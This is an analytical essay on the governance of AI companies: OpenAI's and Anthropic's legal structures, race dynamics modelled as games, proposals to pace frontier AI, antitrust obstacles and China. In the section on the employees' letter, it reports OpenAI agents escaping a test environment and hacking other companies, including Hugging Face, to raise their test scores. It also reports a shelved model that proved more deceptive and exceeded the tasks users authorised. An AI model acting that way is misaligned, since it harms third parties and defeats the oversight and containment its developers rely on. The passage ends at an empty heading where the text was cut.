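Companies that write their own industry's safety rules will probably make them only as strict as their leaders want, so it matters whom those leaders answer to. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual legal structures to keep their leaders working for humanity's benefit even when doing so would reduce profit. But both pay their staff partly in shares and have raised tens of billions of dollars from investors, so almost everyone whose cooperation they need gets richer when the company grows.

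### OpenAI: a charity that needed investors

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose. Usually only the directors or a state's attorney general can sue to enforce such duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

Donations could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI's researchers wanted. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors, kept it under the nonprofit board's control, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. One who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Employees also received stakes in the subsidiary.

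OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. AGI is roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The charter suggested that a better-than-even chance of success within two years might count as close.

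A rival that believed this promise would have less reason to cut corners near the end. But OpenAI itself would decide whether the rival was careful enough and close enough. Keeping the promise could also destroy much of the value of its employees' stakes. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise.

### November 2023: the board dismisses the chief executive

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

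The employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value early that year, and the sale looked doubtful without Altman. Signing the letter was also fairly safe, because Microsoft had promised them work. But money may not have been their main motive, since many employees admired Altman and the directors never gave them a detailed explanation for dismissing him.

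The board still had the legal right to refuse. But if the staff had left, the board would have controlled a company with few people who could build or run its models, while those who left would have continued their work at Microsoft with no nonprofit above them. So even a director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have given in.

The episode's implications for safety are less clear. Fan and Nguyen (2025) note in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that concerns about AI safety featured in explanations of the dismissal, but an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust instead. The board failed to keep a chief executive out, which is not quite the same as failing to stop a dangerous model. Two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

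### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI removed its cap on returns next. In a May 2025 letter to employees, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, Altman said the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Some former employees objected in a brief to a federal court. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had a say, because they supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is headquartered and incorporated.

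In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director. It will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

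The exchange gave the foundation more money if OpenAI does moderately well and less if it does extraordinarily well. Suppose the old caps would have given investors and staff the first $1 trillion of profit and the foundation everything beyond that. If total profit were $500 billion, the foundation would have received nothing under the caps, whereas a 26 percent stake would bring it $130 billion. If total profit were $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the caps, whereas the stake would bring it $1.3 trillion, leaving aside the possible extra shares. The stake is worth more to the foundation as long as total profit is below about $1.35 trillion.

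The attorneys general attached safety conditions. When the business's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A Safety and Security Committee inside the foundation can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker points out that Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model, so the committee has to choose to intervene.

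Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business it is supposed to control. Delaware's attorney general required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the business's board, including the safety committee's chair. The chair, Zico Kolter, already met this requirement. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who can attend the business's board meetings but not vote. By then OpenAI had begun preparing to sell shares to the public. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes OpenAI's June 2026 statement that it had confidentially submitted the paperwork but might not go public for a while.

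These terms are stronger than the ones that failed in 2023, mainly because two public officials can now enforce written commitments. The terms would not stop employees from leaving together again. The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, because the value of its stake affects how much money it can give away.

### Anthropic: a trust that elects directors

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, also as a public benefit corporation. That status mostly protects directors who give up profit for the mission. It does little to force them to do so, because only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two, and courts rarely second-guess such decisions.

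Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, describes how it would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. The trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors.

The trust gained its board majority late and soon lost it. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, the trust was entitled to elect most of the board by 2025 at the latest. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees now formed a majority, but one of them resigned in May. The pseudonymous writer loops calculated in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that this left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break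 a tie. The seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
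| T (one share) | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors and settles most other questions, and the founders win it whenever they agree. If most of them cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

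The founders' extra votes are new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the votes were meant to protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. They do that well, since an investor could buy every Class A share and still lose every general vote in which the founders voted together.

But Anthropic's original design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Gadinis (2026), in lecture slides on AI companies, listed this provision among mechanisms nobody had yet tested. By Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. A smaller check applies when the trust appoints one designated director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct. The board's nominating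 committee can then object and let employees decide.

Requiring employees' agreement is better than letting the founders rewrite the trust alone. However, OpenAI's employees reversed its board's decision in 2023, and Anthropic's employees own shares that would lose value if the trust blocked something profitable. It is also unclear who would enforce the trust's purpose if the trustees became lax. The company and some large, long-standing shareholders can sue them, but shareholders have little reason to sue over a decision that was dangerous and profitable.

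The trustees have no say in daily management, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They mostly act by choosing directors. To stop the release of a model they thought too dangerous, they would have to persuade the board or replace directors, perhaps within days. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule that the board must decide on such a release. OpenAI's safety committee has a clearer power to stop a release.

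### What going public changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company expects to keep about $117 billion, including proceeds from a private sale of non-voting shares to Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies.

Employees can now check the value of their shares every day. If an employee has $5 million in shares and delaying a model lowers the price by 10 percent, she loses $500,000 on paper. But being able to sell her shares also makes it easier for her to leave on principle. Once she has moved her savings elsewhere, her employer and any colleagues who want her to keep quiet have less to threaten her with.

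Shareholders who want more profit have little power over the directors. They can't vote the board out, because the trust chooses four directors and the founders can choose the other three. They can still sell their shares, which lowers the price and makes it harder to recruit staff and raise money.

Anthropic's contracts may restrict it more than its shareholders do. Zinner reports about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter sales at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The money from the flotation could pay the bills through only one long interruption in sales.

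The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Each owns about 240 million, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price, and would have about $4 billion left after keeping the pledge. A one-dollar rise in the share price would then add $48 million to a founder's own fortune instead of $240 million. The pledge therefore weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it, and a founder who cares about the charities still has a reason to want the price to rise. The founders would also keep their voting power. According to Lichtenberg, each could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say over the 50.1 percent vote.

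### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" to describe how market pressure gradually makes public companies drop their social commitments. Suppose a company has a million shares worth $100 each. A bidder offers $110 because it could earn an extra $10 million by polluting, which would do $50 million of harm. A shareholder with 100 shares gains $1,000 by selling. If her sale has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, the expected harm from it is $500, so she sells, even if she cares about other people's losses as much as her own. She would have refused if the decision had been hers alone. Directors who foresee this may let the company pollute under their own management to keep the bidder away.

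Anthropic's founders have blocked this route, since no bidder can buy control from the public. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that AI companies will drift from their missions anyway because of "superstakeholders", the people and firms that a company cannot do without and that also own part of its future profits, such as scarce researchers and suppliers of computing power. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft fitted this description in November 2023. At Anthropic, Amazon and Google held 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the shares after the flotation, and both also supply computing power. Their shares carry no general vote, but their contracts give them other rights. Zinner found no evidence that suppliers had used these rights to pressure the company.

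So far, the theory fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with military contractors, and a federal court ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation. A company that had drifted entirely towards profit would probably have given in. But Anthropic refused before the trust's appointees had a majority on the board, so the refusal is better evidence of the founders' convictions than of the structure's influence. The refusal may also have won Anthropic some customers and recruits.

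Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, have nearly the opposite worry. They criticise both companies for taking billions of dollars from people who want a profit, then letting self-appointed guardians decide how much of it to sacrifice. Ben & Jerry's is an ice-cream maker whose independent board, set up to protect its social mission, fought publicly with its owner, Unilever. Investors in Anthropic can at least read about the arrangement before they buy. The objection to self-appointment is harder to answer, because the public, whom the trustees are supposed to protect, has no say in choosing them.

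A company whose structure limits shareholders' power still faces pressure from competitors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. Trustees who believed this might approve a risky project for the sake of the mission, reasoning that someone less careful would otherwise do it first.

### Foundations that own companies in Denmark

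Denmark has much longer experience of charities that control businesses. Foundations there control Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk, a stake close to the OpenAI Foundation's in OpenAI, but has about 77 percent of the votes. A government agency supervises such foundations.

Steen Thomsen and colleagues reported in 2018 that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Research has generally found foundation-owned companies at least reasonably profitable. So a company can last for decades without profit-seeking owners, which is some evidence against the view that market pressure always overrides a company's mission.

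The Danish foundations that own companies are weaker evidence about safety. Most of them exist to keep a company going and to give away part of its profits, and these two aims rarely conflict. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, funds scientific research with money from beer, and its mission does not require the brewer to sell less. In late 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to replace most of the drug company's independent directors, but its complaint was that they had responded too slowly to a changing market. No Danish foundation has had to tell its company to hold back its most valuable product while competitors went ahead.

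In the Danish research, foundation-owned companies seem to do better when the foundation's board keeps some distance from the company's managers and the board's members think of themselves as owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards provide little distance. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its managers, but the *Harvard Law Review* chapter expresses doubt that people on one-year terms will come to feel like owners. When the chapter was written, two of the first five trustees had left and not been replaced.

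### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different kind of commitment in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI companies would promise to give away a large part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous relative to the world economy. Signing would cost little at first, because such profits were unlikely, and it might earn a company goodwill from governments and its own staff.

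Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year. Under a clause, a company might owe nothing on its first $100 billion of annual profit, 1 percent of the next $900 billion and 20 percent of anything from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. A company with $3 trillion in profit would pay $9 billion plus $400 billion, a total of $409 billion, or about 14 percent of its profit.

The clause is mainly a way to share wealth, but it could also weaken the motive to race. Suppose the winner of a race to build a powerful AI system earns 1,000 and the loser earns 100. Skipping a safety test raises a company's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × (1,000 − 100) = 180. If skipping the test also adds 100 to the company's expected losses from accidents, the company still gains by skipping it. If the winner has to give away half its earnings, the benefit of skipping falls to 0.2 × (500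 − 100) = 80, which is less than the added losses, so the company runs the test.

At a 14 percent rate, the gain would still be about 152, so the company would skip the test. The clause therefore changes the decision only if it takes a large share. A rival that has not signed would still have the full motive to race. The clause also would not deter people who want to win for power or fame, or because they believe nobody else can be trusted with the technology.

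OpenAI's cap on returns was an early and stricter promise of this kind, since everything above the cap went to the nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap once very large profits had become plausible, which is when it would have begun to cost investors money. A company can easily promise away profits that are still remote, because the promise costs investors nothing until those profits are likely, but by then it is hard to keep. A contract that outsiders can enforce would be more durable. Anthropic instead put about 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund before going public. It can't easily take those shares back, but a fixed 5 percent is too small to make winning much less attractive.

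### Who joins, and who leaves

A mission can also make a company more careful by attracting careful people, even if its trustees never overrule anyone. Besley and Ghatak's model suggests that an employer can pay such people less. AI companies have instead offered very large rewards, which makes it harder to tell who came for the mission. In Barfort and colleagues' survey of Danish students, higher public-sector pay seemed likely to attract more of the dishonest ones, which gives some reason to worry about the AI companies' rewards.

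Careful staff can also leave. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned, saying the company had put products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic. If many people do the same, Anthropic becomes more cautious and OpenAI less so, and comparing the two companies exaggerates how much Anthropic's structure has improved safety overall. The public gains only if careful people have more influence at Anthropic than they had at OpenAI, or if Anthropic attracts people who would otherwise have worked outside the field.

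The same applies to the people at the top. After Altman's return, OpenAI replaced directors who had focused on safety with people mostly from government and the technology industry. Anthropic's first trustees largely shared the outlook of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. By November 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. They may be just as willing as the first trustees to stop a release, and are perhaps more likely to be believed if they do, but none of them has spent a career studying how AI systems fail.

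## AI companies and their employees try to agree on a slower pace

Trustees can restrain their own company, but they can't stop a rival from taking its customers while it waits. In 2026, AI companies and their employees therefore looked for ways to slow down together. The difficulty of doing this depends on what each company expects to gain by racing, as a two-player game shows.

### Slowing down when the rival might not

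Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down for safety or to race. They earn 3 each if both slow down and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Each company earns more by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and earn 2, though both would earn 3 if they both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the term for the AI companies in the summer of 2026.

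But racing may also endanger the company that does it. Suppose each company expects racing to cost it 1.5 in added risk to itself, for example from an accident that drives away its customers. One company's earnings are then:

| | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, ignoring the risk to itself | 4 | 2 |
| Race, counting the risk to itself | 2.5 | 0.5 |

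A company that takes the risk into account does best by doing what its rival does, which makes this an assurance game. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, the company earns 3*p* on average by slowing down and 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) by racing, so slowing down is better when *p* is more than one half.

In the assurance game, neither company wants to break a pause that the other is keeping, so verification is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company would cheat even if it knew its rival had stopped, so someone has to penalise racing. A guaranteed penalty of 1.5 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game, and one above 2 would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the penalties must be twice as large.

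The more AI companies there are, the harder it is for each to be confident that the others will slow down. If a company has four rivals, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all four do is 41 percent. A company that is willing to slow down only if all four rivals do would therefore race.

Companies may disagree about which game they are playing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. A company in the assurance game would behave this way. A company that thinks the danger is small, or that most of the harm would fall on other people, is still in the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even selfish actors misjudge their position, because they may overestimate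 the prize and because racing makes their opponents more likely to race.

People also race for reasons other than the payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Unsafe choices increased a participant's private risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers concluded that participants' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices, and that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also played a part.

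### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models companies that choose how careful to be, instead of only whether to race. Each company has a level of skill and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The company whose skill minus safety is highest builds the AI first, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A company scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a company thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

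Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*, and would then score roughly that amount. If it lets the leader win, it scores (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is its enmity towards the leader. It therefore overtakes the leader whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e* without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the lead raises it to 85 percent, while halving enmity instead lowers it to 40 percent.

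Armstrong and his colleagues also found that knowing more can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams each have a skill level equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is complete. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both skills are public, the average lead is one third, so average safety falls to one third.

This suggests that inspectors should tell rivals whether a company is keeping its promises, but not how advanced its AI systems are. The result is a weak argument against inspection itself, because the harmful knowledge in the model is about the teams' skill, and the teams have no agreement for anyone to verify. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real companies release one system after another and can recover from losing a round.

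### Promises made before 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company, xAI, the same year.

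Companies then made less demanding promises. In 2023 several promised the White House that they would test their models, protect them from theft and share information about risks. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on these promises in 2025, using what each had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53 percent overall, but only 17 percent for protecting model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, but a promise that outsiders cannot check gives rivals little assurance. The Frontier Model Forum helped its members share information but could not penalise them.

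At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining the risks they would not accept. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted 12 companies with published frameworks, but each company set its own limits. In 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a detailed safety report. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

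Two leading companies then weakened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate, arguing that stopping would not help if others carried on. Both changes fit the assurance game, in which a company restrains itself only while it trusts its rivals to do the same. They also show that the original promises were easy to make, since a limit doesn't restrict a company until one of its models gets near it.

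### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to improve their test scores. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

A week later, employees of several rival companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately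 pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Signing was fairly safe for employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an OpenAI statement that the world might one day need to pace AI development. An employee who signed therefore risked much less than Daniel Kokotajlo did when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

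Still, staff at each company learned from the letter that hundreds of people at its rivals shared their concern, which matters when everyone is waiting for everyone else to act. But the signatories did not threaten to do anything if the government ignored them. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, had threatened to leave in November 2023, and they got their chief executive back within days.

### Four rivals agree in public

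On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with China. He considered this urgent because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet.

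He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how dangerous models would behave. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They gave up almost nothing by endorsing it, and they may have gained some influence over new laws, since the midterm elections were 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

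Letting in outside evaluators was a more substantial step. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes outsiders with offices, access badges and company laptops, who could discover embarrassing facts or trade secrets. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. In November, after studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR's researchers reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Because this finding was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, it is some evidence that such access can produce honest reports.

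Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. The company may have given up less than it seemed to, since Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the end of September. That week Trump called the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start.

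### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, a safety chief at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users authorised.

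OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales and attention, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also had a strong commercial reason to wait, because customers do not want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The decision shows that OpenAI's tests could stop a release, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that customers liked and that endangered only other people.

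### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay that outlined legislation. He wanted risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. He also wanted the government to be able to block the training or use of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

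He also announced two voluntary steps. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

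Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, it was risking half its lead. But it could still sell its existing models, and its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. A single day's rise can have many causes, but investors showed no sign of punishing the company.

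The public gained much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued, so the company can start training in January with better methods than it had in November.

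Waiting periods would do more, because they would apply to one model after another. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made their own calculation of how long such rules would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The estimated delays are:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
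|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days or more | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. They say the delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. None of the figures comes close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

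That is a fair criticism of the wait as a way to buy time, but the training delay was also meant to improve protection against theft, which could be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. The wait also gives Anthropic practice with a rule that a government could later lengthen and apply to everyone, as Lifland acknowledges.

Amodei hopes that such steps will spread through competition for staff. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is a clever use of esteem and takes little effort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence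 so that it can lead on safety, which pushes its rivals to race too, although by Amodei's own account Anthropic could still influence them from second place. Recruitment probably works best for practices that are easy to copy, unlike a long pause.

### Would a joint pause be legal?

American competition law bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm they do, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to restrict output. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

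He illustrates this with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop work on it and notify other companies, which would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, greater if each makes a separate contract with the same auditor, and large if the companies sign a contract with one another to pause.

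Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code puts public safety first, banned its members from competing on price because it said cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. A court might be more sympathetic about a catastrophic risk, but a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages. Nine days after the chief executives' statements in September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

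AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Nasdaq dealers' tacit agreement on prices is a good reason to be suspicious, since the dealers too policed one another effectively.

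An antitrust exemption may not be necessary. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department can, for example, review a proposed collaboration and state whether it intends to challenge it. Altman said OpenAI did not need an exemption to start addressing safety. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified danger levels, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private pact with penalties, but a much smaller one to outside evaluators, companies deciding separately to wait, or legislation.

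### Do the companies mean it?

A company that is ahead, as Anthropic was in September, has a selfish reason to support a slowdown, which may preserve its lead. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit.

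Altman and Hassabis also supported pacing, although a freeze might have left their companies behind Anthropic. But all of the largest companies could benefit from rules that hurt smaller ones, so their agreement does not rule out self-interest. The limits a company accepts for itself are better evidence of its motives. Anthropic delayed its own training and let evaluators in before any law required it to, which partly answers Sacks's challenge.

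Amodei's legislative proposals also differ from what a company seeking regulatory capture would normally want. He argued that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm caused by their carelessness. His plan is therefore harder to dismiss as self-serving, though the details of a testing law could still favour companies with large legal and security teams.

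### China and the companies that stay out

A national law could bind an American company that refused to join a slowdown, but not a Chinese one. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That would be long enough for a 60-day waiting period, if the waiting period delays superintelligence by about four months. It would not be long enough for the year or two he would like, unless China also slowed down or export controls on advanced chips lengthened the lead.

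He thinks the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as helping people make biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The two governments have made a small start by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

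Lifland thinks Amodei relies too much on slowing down at home, and that an agreement with China is probably essential because making superintelligence safe would take many years. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if China were determined to race, and then as slowly as it could. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take, and nobody has a reliable estimate. Lifland's plan would also give up some of the American lead before anyone knew whether China would respond.

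### What the Montreal Protocol did about outsiders

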